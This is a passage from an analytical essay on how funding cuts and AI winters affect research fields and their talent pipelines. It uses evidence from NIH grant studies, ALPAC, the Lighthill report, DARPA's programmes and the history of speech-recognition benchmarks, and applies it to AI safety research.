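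A shortage of money was not the only cause. Platformer obtained a recording in which a Microsoft executive attributed the October 2022 reorganisation to pressure from senior management to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft was about to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. Like Anthropic's weakening of its commitment to pause, the episode is therefore partly evidence about the effects of competition. It is a poor guide to what companies would do if they had less to invest in AI.

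Some expertise survived outside the companies. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In August 2023 it helped run a public event at which more than 2,000 people looked for faults in chatbots from leading developers. However, her former colleagues could no longer examine Twitter's algorithms, because that work required access to the company's data.

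### Gaps in science funding

American biomedical research provides a cleaner test, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes renews a laboratory's grant late for administrative reasons. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payments to tax and census records. They compared people in laboratories whose renewal came more than 30 days late with people in laboratories without such a delay. Their difference-in-differences design compares how each group's outcomes changed over time, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

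In laboratories that relied on a single R01, the NIH's standard research grant, a funding gap raised the share of people not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase, implying a usual rate of about 7.5%. About half of these additional people appeared to have left the country permanently, and they published far less afterwards. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers were hit hardest, while faculty largely kept their jobs. Five years later, the share of people without American jobs was still elevated, although university employment had recovered.

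An additional loss of three people in a hundred is small, but it resulted from only a temporary gap in funding before the NIH renewed the grants. Safety groups in a downturn could face a gap of years, with no promise of renewal. AI researchers, unlike biomedical trainees, can also usually find well-paid work in industry. In a downturn confined to AI, they might take other software jobs and be hard to win back.

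In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied deeper cuts, in which federal funding for a narrow field temporarily dropped by at least 40%. They followed about 18,000 people at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. Affected researchers published about 15% fewer papers than researchers in other fields. The missing papers were disproportionately basic research and work that would have been cited often. Researchers' chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80%, with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers affected most.

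The cuts to these fields were temporary, but individual researchers' funding stayed lower for much longer. Nearly all the damage was to researchers who had not won a grant recently and so needed a new one when the money ran out. Two equally good researchers could fare very differently because one had renewed a grant the year before.

Private money replaced part of the lost funding. Researchers' total funding fell by only 14%, and funding from companies rose by 29% in fields that had any private funding. Researchers became roughly twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but the additional patents tended to be of lower quality, and companies owned more of them. An earlier version of the study, Babina, He and colleagues' *The Color of Money*, also found that researchers with a larger federal share of funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established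 company.

University safety groups that lost public grants during a boom might turn to AI developers in the same way. They could keep working, but the developers might want more control over what the groups studied and published. In an AI winter, the developers would also be short of money, so losing grants would come closer to losing all funding. In a partial precedent, the defence agency DARPA cut its university funding for computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004. The government cited growing corporate support as one reason for the cut, but that reason could not apply if companies were cutting back too.

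### Why survivors can look stronger

After a funding loss, the remaining researchers may be more productive on average than the field was before, even if none of them has improved. Suppose a field has 20 researchers who each write three good papers a year and 80 who each write one. Together they write 140, or 1.4 per person. If half of the second group leaves, the remaining 60 people write 100. The average rises to 1.67, but the field's output falls by 29%.

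In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) tested whether this kind of selection explains why some scientists do well after a failure. They compared young scientists whose R01 grant applications between 1990 and 2005 scored just above the level needed for funding with those who scored just below it. The two groups were almost identical before the decision, after which the funded scientists received an average of $1.3 million over five years.

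Narrowly missing an NIH grant gave applicants an additional 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. But for those who stayed, 16.1% of their papers over the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for applicants who narrowly won a grant. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person, even though those who missed out received less NIH money at first.

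Wang and colleagues tested whether the people who had narrowly failed did better only because the weakest of them had dropped out. They removed enough winners to equalise the dropout rates, choosing those with few highly cited papers, which gave the remaining winners an artificial advantage. The people who had narrowly failed still did better. This selection may explain part of the difference but doesn't seem to explain all of it, so some people probably did improve after the setback.

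Suppose 100 winners all stay in research, 87.4 of 100 unsuccessful applicants stay, and everyone who stays publishes ten papers. The winners produce 1,000 papers, of which 133 are highly cited. The unsuccessful group produces 874, of which about 141 are highly cited. On these figures, the unsuccessful group loses about an eighth of its people and papers but still produces slightly more highly cited papers than the winners.

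This is the best evidence in these studies that a funding loss need not do lasting damage, but it has limited bearing on an AI winter. The NIH had not cut its total spending, and the money these applicants missed went to scientists much like them. The unsuccessful applicants could also apply again, and in the second five years they received as much NIH funding as the winners. All of them were already qualified to lead a project, so the study does not cover students who never reach that point. Wang and colleagues warn against putting obstacles in the way of young scientists, because only those who stay in research can become stronger.

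A recession can even improve academic recruitment. *The Allocation of Talent over the Business Cycle* (Böhm and Watzinger, 2015) studied economists who began or finished their doctorates in good and bad economic times. Graduates from recession years were more likely to stay in academia and published 12% more per graduate over the following decade, weighted by impact, according to LSE's *Recruiting talented researchers is easier in recessions* (2014). The average includes graduates who left academia, so the increase is not merely the result of weaker researchers dropping out.

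Their explanation is that universities kept hiring while businesses hired less, so talented people chose the more stable career. AI safety would benefit in the same way only if its jobs were more secure than the alternatives. A government institute with a budget fixed for several years could recruit well after a crash in AI shares, but a non-profit that depended on those shares would be laying off staff at the same time as the companies.

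### American science cuts in 2025 and 2026

Recent cuts to American science are larger than the gaps that Tham and colleagues studied, though it is too early to know their effect on careers. The NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, 22% fewer than the average of 16,099 over the previous ten years, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025). R01 grants fell by 24%, or about 1,300 awards. The agency also funded fewer early-career researchers than in any similar period since 2016. ITIF is a think tank that favours government support for science, but these are counts of awards and leave little room for interpretation.

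The number of grants fell partly because the government told the NIH to pay several years of funding up front on more of its grants. This protects the researchers who receive those grants but leaves less money for new awards during the changeover, which hurts newcomers most. Longer grants would also protect safety groups, but a donor who switched to them during a downturn would face the same choice between keeping existing teams and funding new ones.

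The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the university research in computer science. In spring 2025 it offered 1,000 graduate fellowships, about half as many as the year before, and later added 500. For 2027 the government proposed cutting the agency's budget by 55%. According to Sweaty Spice's *The Defense Held and the Building Emptied Anyway*, a blog post that draws on the agency's budget documents, the NSF would then make 2,100 research grants instead of the 5,800 it made in 2025, and the number of people it supports would fall from 305,400 to 94,100. Congress had rejected a similar proposal for 2026. But a professor deciding whether to accept a doctoral student has to guess how much funding there will be over the next five years, so even a defeated proposal may reduce admissions.

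Some of the people who leave may find work in other countries, and a safety researcher who moves from Boston to Paris can still work in the field. A European Commission spokesman told Scientific American that Europe offers "stable and long-term funding", which researchers can no longer take for granted elsewhere. But the people who left American employment in Tham and colleagues' study published much less afterwards, so many of them probably did not move to equivalent research jobs abroad.

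### The safety talent pipeline

People enter safety research through summer courses, short fellowships, doctorates and first jobs. A loss of funding affects some of these stages sooner than others. The durations in the table are approximate and vary by country and employer.

| Stage | Usual length | What happens when money runs short | Time needed to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course or fellowship | 2–6 months | Organisers cancel the next intake | Several months |
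| Doctorate | 3–6 years | Universities admit fewer students but usually support current ones | 3–6 years until new students graduate |
| First research job | 1–3 years | Employers freeze hiring within weeks | Almost none if candidates are still available |
| Leading a team | Many years | The team breaks up when its reserves run out | Often 5–10 years to train a replacement from the start |

Entry-level hiring and intakes for short programmes are likely to stop first, because cancelling them breaks no contract. The collapse of FTX fits this pattern, since many of the Future Fund's grants paid for a summer's study or a career change. Doctoral admissions can also be cut quickly. In March 2025 the UMass Chan Medical School withdrew its offers to new biomedical students because it was uncertain about federal funding. Students already on a course are safer, though the Cambridge student's case shows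 the risk of depending on a single donor for a place.

When funding falls, the training programmes that stop first are sometimes easier to replace than those that stop later. An organiser can run a fellowship again within months of receiving money, as long as the mentors still work in the field. Losing a class of doctoral students causes a shortage of researchers that appears years later and that money cannot fix quickly.

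An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 10% of them leave each year and 100 newcomers replace them. A downturn stops all hiring for three years, after which employers again hire 100 people a year if they can find them. In one version, newcomers need only a few months of training. In the other, they need a five-year doctorate, and universities admit no students during the downturn.

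| Years since the downturn began | Researchers, if training takes months | Researchers, if training takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 (downturn ends) | 729 | 729 |
| 5 | 780 | 780 |
| 8 | 840 | 569 |
| 10 | 870 | 651 |

Both versions begin to recover in the same way, because students admitted before the downturn are still graduating. In the second version, no one graduates in the sixth, seventh or eighth year, so the field is at its smallest five years after funding returned. Measuring the loss at the end of the downturn would miss more than a third of the eventual total. The example is exaggerated, since universities would probably admit some students and employers could hire from related subjects.

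Much AI safety work in 2026 is closer to the first version. Many technical researchers come from software engineering or other parts of machine learning, and short fellowships can teach them what they lack. If donors paid for 200 newcomers a year after the downturn, the field in the first version would have more than 1,000 researchers again within three years. The newcomers would need enough experienced people to train and supervise them, so keeping team leaders employed during a downturn may matter more than keeping every fellowship open.

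Some research would still be harder to rebuild. Theoretical work often requires years of study, and teams that examine the inner workings of models may rely on methods they never wrote down. Losing doctoral funding for three years could leave such research short of people for most of a decade, even if the field as a whole regained its former size.

Missed growth would add to the loss. Technical safety research roughly doubled in the three years to 2025. If a three-year downturn prevented it from doubling again, the field would have half the researchers it would otherwise have had, even if it regained its old size by the end.

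## What happened to money and people in the downturns of the 1970s and 1980s

The studies of interrupted grants follow people for ten years at most, so they cannot show how long a whole field takes to recover. Earlier AI downturns ended long enough ago that historians can trace them from the first cut to the recovery. American agencies gave up on machine translation in the 1960s. In the early 1970s, the British research council and the US Defense Department withdrew support from some kinds of AI research, and in the late 1980s, companies and governments cut back at the same time. Only the late 1980s downturn clearly shrank AI as a whole.

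### Machine translation and the 1966 report

During the 1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation began paying for research on computers that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. In 1964 they funded a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to advise them on whether to continue. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it, as Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*.

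ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons to fund machine translation research. The work might be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it might soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee judged machine translation almost entirely by the second standard, which largely settled the outcome, and found no need for it to meet. About 500 translators were looking for work through the government employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators. Unedited machine output was cheap to produce but took about twice as long to read, so human translation cost less overall for any document with more than 20 readers.

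ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received nearer $12–13 million, or roughly $1.25 million a year, because ALPAC's total included foreign projects, linguistics with little connection to translation, and probably a lot of computer equipment. ALPAC's chairman proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the broader study of language with computers. Under this proposal, the government would spend more on language research, but on different projects.

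According to a covering letter, the chairman made this proposal because officials at the academy feared that agencies reading the report on its own might stop supporting computational linguistics as well. The report left many linguists and computer scientists convinced that machine translation had failed. *The Future of MT* (Troike, 1976) says the report led to the "virtual elimination" of government support for machine translation research. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding did not return for about twenty years.

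The decline had begun before the report. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been cutting their spending for four or five years. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funds since 1963. A few others outlasted the report. Wayne State University's ran until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and the Texas group restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. The committee did not cause the whole collapse, but its report made the decline hard to reverse.

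Some people had also left early. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded a company, where he built a forerunner of Systran, a translation system that the US Air Force and the European Commission later used. Hutchins writes that for those who stayed, an interest in machine translation became something to keep quiet about.

Customers kept using the old programs. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations because they arrived quickly. In 1976 Oak Ridge and an Air Force base were still producing thousands of translations a year with programs based on research nearly twenty years old. AI companies in a downturn could likewise keep selling their existing models long after they stopped paying anyone to study them.

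### The Lighthill report and Edinburgh

In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most university research. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's review was meant to help the council decide which funding requests to approve. McCarthy noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40.

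Historians differ on how far the council had decided the result in advance. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, draws on Lighthill's papers and gives a milder account. The council steered Lighthill at the start, but he had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He would probably have disliked Michie's work even without any steering.

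According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill approved of research on factory automation, which had produced real gains, and of computer work that had helped psychologists and neurologists. He dismissed research meant to join the two in a general science of intelligent machines, which was Michie's ambition. The council published his review as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments by four other scientists. Michie attacked it, and was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been hasty and unqualified. But Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with it, and Michie's colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins disputed only one point.

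The Edinburgh researchers also had opponents within the university. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, found that the concentration of talent and publicity in AI, and its light teaching load, had antagonised other departments. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied vision. Gregory was already working in Bristol when Lighthill consulted him for the report, so he did not leave because of the cuts that followed it.

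Lighthill also claimed in this letter that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university could reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Michie accepted early retirement that year. Lighthill had an obvious interest in saying so, but AI research at Edinburgh did survive. A month before the letter, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had reviewed British AI and recommended a significant upgrading of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had supported Lighthill's conclusions nine years before. His new recommendation suggests that the department still had enough expertise to be worth expanding, but not enough people or equipment. From 1983, the British government and industry spent about £350 million on computing, including AI, through the Alvey programme, which ended a lean period of about ten years for the researchers who had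 stayed.

Some researchers moved abroad. Harry Barrow, who had worked on Edinburgh's robots and was among the people Lighthill consulted, went to SRI, a research institute in California. Geoffrey Hinton, later a leader in neural networks, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and took a post in San Diego. But we can't tell from individual careers how many people left because of Lighthill's report. Britain was already worried about losing scientists to America and had published an official "Brain Drain" report in 1967, when AI money was still plentiful.

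The damage to training may have been greater than one would guess from the number of jobs. Agar quotes a complaint from the period about "the one postgraduate course (at Edinburgh)". If that was the only such course in Britain, a decision about one laboratory affected much of the country's supply of new AI researchers.

### The defence agency's new rules

American AI depended even more heavily on a single source, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly provided over half of the world's AI funding in the 1960s. Most of ARPA's AI money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford. The agency chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific.

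During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress came to think the military had too much influence over universities. Congress began restricting the Defense Department's basic research in 1969, and Haigh dates the explicit ban on ARPA projects without a direct military purpose to 1973. The agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The National Science Foundation took on more of the responsibility for basic research, and laboratories that still received DARPA money had to justify it in military terms.

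The usual account, in which this change and the Lighthill report together brought on the first AI winter, is too simple. In that account, by 1974 AI researchers could hardly find money and DARPA had cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University. But DARPA's five-year speech programme, in which Carnegie Mellon took part, ran until 1976. Haigh also finds it unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one British laboratory had any wide effect abroad. Congress changed the rules for reasons that had little to do with how well AI worked.

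Peter Hart's career shows how a researcher could respond to a funding cut. Hart helped build a mobile robot at SRI. When ARPA's money for it ran out, he switched to expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and worked on one for geologists. He then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 he founded an expert-systems company with another former SRI researcher, Richard Duda. The cut ended his robot project and pushed him towards applications, but he stayed in AI and moved into industry just as money was pouring into it.

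### Whether there was a winter in the 1970s

Haigh disputes that the 1970s were an AI winter. He points out that the story comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, and he looked for figures that would show the field shrinking.

The best of these is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. Membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. The ACM grew by less than half over the same nine years, so AI was attracting a rising share of its members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through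 the 1970s.

Membership is a weak measure of research, because joining required a subscription but not a grant or a job in AI. SIGART's bulletin later described a large outer circle of people in other fields who thought AI might be useful to them. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science awarded by American institutions also rose, from 2,388 at the start of the 1970s to 15,121 ten years later, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the next column in Haigh's series in Communications of the ACM. That growth of about 20% a year was close to SIGART's, so much of the new membership may have come from a growing supply of computer scientists rather than special enthusiasm for AI.

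Still, an AI winter requires a loss of interest as well as money, and interest in AI was not falling while its society's membership tripled and its main conference drew a thousand people. The usual account is right only about some narrower losses. Michie's laboratory lost its standing, American machine translation lost most of its support, and a few elite American laboratories lost easy money from the Defense Department. Haigh suggests that these losses came to stand for the whole field because people at those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, while AI was spreading to many universities that had never had an ARPA contract.

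A funder can thus seriously harm a few groups while the field around them grows. Neither a count of all AI researchers nor interviews with Michie's staff would alone have shown both the trouble at Edinburgh and the growth elsewhere.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The 1980s boom began with programs that seemed to save money. The most famous was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out the parts needed for each customer's order. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and its first version had 480 rules. DEC said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

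Companies formed quickly to sell similar systems and the tools to build them. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, co-founded three, and McDermott founded another. Hart recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. A few months' experience was enough to get a well-paid AI job. Feigenbaum also persuaded many Americans that Japan's Fifth Generation project would let the country overtake the United States in computing, which helped bring back government money.

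Most customers then found that they could not keep the systems working. Hand-written rules had to be updated whenever the products or procedures they described changed, so companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire other experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been less than $9 million, under a quarter of the savings DEC claimed. DEC could afford that because it configured so many complicated orders. Companies with smaller problems also needed these scarce specialists, whom the boom had made expensive.

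McDermott had predicted on the 1984 panel that disappointed customers would keep paying as long as some systems proved useful. His own system proved useful at DEC, but many customers left anyway.

The market for specialised computers collapsed for a different reason, competition from cheaper hardware. Many AI programs were written in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers, and researchers from MIT had founded two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., to sell workstations built for it at tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough for most users, so Lisp machines would have been in trouble even if expert systems had gone on selling. Sales fell sharply, and Lisp Machines went bankrupt that year. Symbolics lasted until 1993, although popular histories often say that an industry worth half a billion dollars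 vanished almost overnight.

### The cuts within Strategic Computing

DARPA returned to AI on a large scale in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote its history, put the extra spending on computer research at about $1 billion over ten years. Only part of this was for AI, since the programme also funded microelectronics and parallel supercomputers. DARPA persuaded Congress to back the plan by promising military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. DARPA assumed that expert systems, computer vision and language understanding were nearly ready and mainly needed faster computers.

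Speech recognition progressed well, but several other projects disappointed. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. In the usual account, the mathematician Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of the agency's computing office that year, cut AI funding severely because he saw little substance in expert systems. Haigh points out that wider cuts to the federal budget during Ronald Reagan's presidency also contributed to the loss of funding.

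According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and redirect its research towards high-performance computing. The agency kept funding computer science but moved money from reasoning programs to machines for numerical calculation, so a computer architect at the same university as an AI researcher might have noticed no downturn. Some of the abandoned work survived. Carnegie Mellon kept its own group on self-driving vehicles, and later developers built on its results.

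Ron Ohlander of DARPA told the 1984 panel to expect steady or growing government support, but within four years he was proved wrong. Drew McDermott's worst case was closer to what happened, though it did not fully come true, since the Japanese government kept the Fifth Generation project running until 1992 rather than abandoning it at once.

### Who left after the boom

In *Between the Booms*, his Communications of the ACM article on the years that followed, Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors moved to other branches of computing in large numbers. Grants became harder to win, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The economists who studied gaps in biomedical funding found the same division, in which faculty mostly kept their jobs and junior people left.

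Corporate staff often kept doing much the same work under another name. In the 1990s software companies sold systems of encoded rules as "business logic", and similar methods became central to network security. A programmer who wrote expert systems in 1986 could be writing rules for a bank ten years later without appearing in any count of AI researchers. Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to encode common-sense knowledge, began inside an industrial research consortium. When the consortium broke up in 1994, the project continued at a private company.

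Not every researcher who moved did so for lack of money. Hinton had joined Carnegie Mellon by the mid-1980s, when American AI had plenty of defence funding. He soon left for Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists' work on Reagan's missile-defence programme.

The table sets Haigh's measures for the 1970s beside those for the period after the boom.

| Measure | 1970s | After the boom of the 1980s |
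|---|---|---|
| Attendance at AI conferences | Nearly 1,000 at the main one in 1977 | Fell from 1986 until about 1999, recovered in the early 2010s |
| The phrase "artificial intelligence" in books | Rose steadily | By 2010, less than a third of its peak |
| ACM's recommended curriculum | An elective course in 1978 | A subject for all computer science students in 1991 |
| Turing Awards for AI, computing's highest honour | Two, in 1971 and 1975 | None from 1995 to 2010 |

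Conference attendance declined for about 13 years and then took about as long to recover. The decline probably exaggerates the loss of researchers, because the conferences of the mid-1980s had become like trade shows, and salespeople and corporate visitors would have been the first to stop coming. But even if few professors left, the field missed about 25 years of growth.

AI teaching hardly followed the market. The ACM made AI part of the curriculum for all computer science students in 1991, when the downturn was well under way. When Haigh studied at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, four AI lecturers taught a degree specialisation there with help from postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Departments plan courses and permanent posts over many years, which protects them from a sudden fall in interest.

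Student numbers are harder to interpret. According to federal education statistics, American universities awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1986 but only about 25,000 a year in the early 1990s, and the number did not pass its 1986 peak until 2001. The AI winter cannot have been the main cause of the fall, because a degree takes about four years and many of the students missing by 1990 had chosen another subject before the AI market collapsed. These degrees also cover all of computing, and most of the people who earned them never worked on AI.

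Differences in what researchers called their work complicate every measure of the decline. Because AI had a bad reputation, many neural network researchers preferred to call their subject machine learning. They attended a separate conference, which began in 1987 and eventually grew much larger than the main American AI meeting. A count of books that used the phrase "artificial intelligence" would miss those that discussed machine learning without it, which would look like a loss of interest in the field. The decline was also not worldwide. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

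Even after these corrections, there is good evidence of an AI winter from the late 1980s. Start-ups and corporate groups lost customers and investors, DARPA cut its spending, university grants became scarcer, and conference attendance fell for more than a decade. Most people with permanent jobs kept them. The lasting loss was to people who would otherwise have joined them, and those who never entered the field don't appear in records of who worked in AI.

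### How far the comparison with 2026 goes

Frontier developers now depend on private money rather than grants, so no committee could end their work by finding that the government doesn't need it. But they have to earn back what they spend on computing, which Michie's laboratory did not have to do.

Commercial and academic funding are still connected. Ted Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and argues that commercial hopes drive the booms, but the busts affect research funding as well as investment. This describes the late 1980s well but not the 1960s and 1970s, because machine translation and Michie's robots had little commercial investment to lose. A fall in AI shares in 2026 would be more like the late 1980s, so the warning from the 25-year recovery is more relevant than the reassurance from SIGART's growth.

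Today's AI industry is also far larger. The market for Lisp machines and their software was worth half a billion dollars in 1987, or about $1.5 billion in today's money. OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion, more than thirty times that. Size doesn't fully protect an industry, since a larger one also has larger debts and more people to lay off. But if today's AI revenue fell by 90%, it would still be larger than the Lisp machine market ever was.

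AI products are also more widely used now than in the earlier downturns. Dozens of scientists read machine translations in 1966, and DEC's factories depended on XCON in 1989. Large numbers of people and companies now pay for chatbots and coding tools. These products do not need a specialist to rewrite their rules whenever a customer's business changes, which removes one cause of the 1980s bust. Customers may still not pay enough to cover the cost of training new models, and machine translation at Oak Ridge stayed in use for years without paying for any further research.

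Safety research has fewer of these advantages than the AI industry. It had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly the number of members SIGART had when the Lighthill report appeared. Outside the companies, it relies on a handful of donors and governments. A non-profit whose main funder changes its mind in 2027 could end up in much the same position as Michie's laboratory in 1973, even if the AI industry is still growing.

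## What kind of research was done in the lean years

*A brief history of AI* (2021) argues that the second AI winter made researchers more conservative, so they turned to established statistical theory and began comparing their methods on public test data. If scarce funding has this effect, a new downturn might make safety research slower but more careful.

"Careful" here means four things that can be checked: researchers test methods on shared data, follow up or repeat earlier results, ground their methods in mathematics, and claim no more than they have shown. A field can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

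Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts read 150 of the 160 papers from the main American AI conference of 1990, held in the middle of the downturn. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) records what each paper offered as evidence.

| What the paper contained | Share of 150 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 89% |
| Trials beyond a single example | 42% |
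| Theorems and proofs about a model | 33% |
| A demonstration of performance | 30% |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 17% |
| A negative result | 3% |

Many of these researchers were good at mathematics but poor at experiments. Of the papers built around formal models or algorithms, about three quarters gave only an abstract example or none. Of those that described whole systems, 41% offered nothing beyond one illustration. Cohen relied on a single reader, and nobody checked that reader's judgements. There is no comparable survey from the boom, so we can't tell from these figures whether standards had risen or fallen. But careful testing was still not the norm after several years of shrinking budgets.

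### Speech recognition and the common test

Speech research is the best case for the view that a downturn improves standards. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had chaired ALPAC, published a letter complaining that speech researchers wrote elaborate programs, learned nothing certain from them and did not build on one another's work. According to the linguist Mark Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010), the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. The US Defense Department paid for one more speech programme in the early 1970s, then funded little speech research for about ten years.

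IBM carried on with its own money. Frederick Jelinek, who led its speech group from 1972, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the company feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. Speech recognition promised to use a lot of it. His group treated the problem as one of probability. Given a recorded sound A, the program looked for the sentence W that maximised:

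P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that a person saying W would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say W. The group estimated the second by counting how often each sequence of three words appeared in a large body of text. One of IBM's linguists had promised to write "a little grammar" to help with this but never did.

Jelinek's group also measured how hard each task was, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the program has to choose between at each point. IBM's first task had a perplexity of about 7, while Jelinek puts the Defense Department's at about 2. The department had declared its programme a success because it met its goals, but those goals were easier than they looked.

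When DARPA resumed funding speech recognition research in the mid-1980s, it required the researchers it funded to take common tests. Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed that researchers compete to transcribe recordings their programs had never processed, as Koch and Peterson describe in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical program won clearly.

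Results like these were informative because of how the test was built. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions that are together enough for a test score to predict performance on new data. The developers must not have used the test data to build the program. The examples must be independent samples from the same source as the data the program will meet later. There must also be enough of them. If a program gets a proportion p of n independent words wrong, the standard error of that proportion is:

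√(p(1 − p) / n)

For an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points on a test of 1,000 words and 0.3 on a test of 10,000. A program that scored one percentage point better than another on the smaller test might have been lucky.

### Scarcity or the funders' conditions

Speech researchers were short of public money for about ten years and did not adopt common tests, now called benchmarks, in that time. The idea was already available, since an engineer named Bill Highleyman had shared a set of handwritten characters with other researchers by post around 1959. But *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "hibernated throughout the 1970s". They spread in speech research once a funder required them.

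The practice of testing rival methods on fixed data came from IBM, which had plenty of money, and speech research was not short of funding after 1986 either. Liberman writes that the tests gave DARPA proof of gradual progress, which it could use to justify decades of stable funding before there was a product that everyone wanted. With that money, researchers could do slow, careful work, and their many small improvements added up to usable speech recognition and translation.

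The shortage of money helped in two ways. First, it gave DARPA more power over researchers. One complained that DARPA's tests were like being back in first grade, but Koch and Peterson think researchers were more willing to accept the tests because money was short. Second, it encouraged researchers to share data. In the mid-1980s, Jelinek wanted to cut his group's costs by sharing dictionaries and collections of text with others, and his proposals to DARPA helped create the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes such material.

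DARPA mainly wanted to persuade sceptics that the new programme would not repeat the old one's exaggerations. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne was still stressing "objective performance evaluation". Researchers in written language felt pressure to measure their results later. Those interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no particular results, and dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s. One credited Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001 and demanded numbers. The field was expanding by then, so a lack of funding cannot explain why its standards rose.

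Some people adopted the methods voluntarily. Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* describes a researcher trained in formal grammar who was sure that Jelinek's approach could not be useful, but came to accept it after years of meeting him at DARPA's workshops and elsewhere. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts how David Aha, a graduate student, put datasets online for anyone to download. His collection became a standard resource for machine learning and required very little money.

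The pioneers of this work also made modest claims. Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical methods in language research, writes in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) that all they wanted in the early 1990s was "a seat at the table". Being in the minority may have made them modest as much as the state of AI funding did.

### The move to probability

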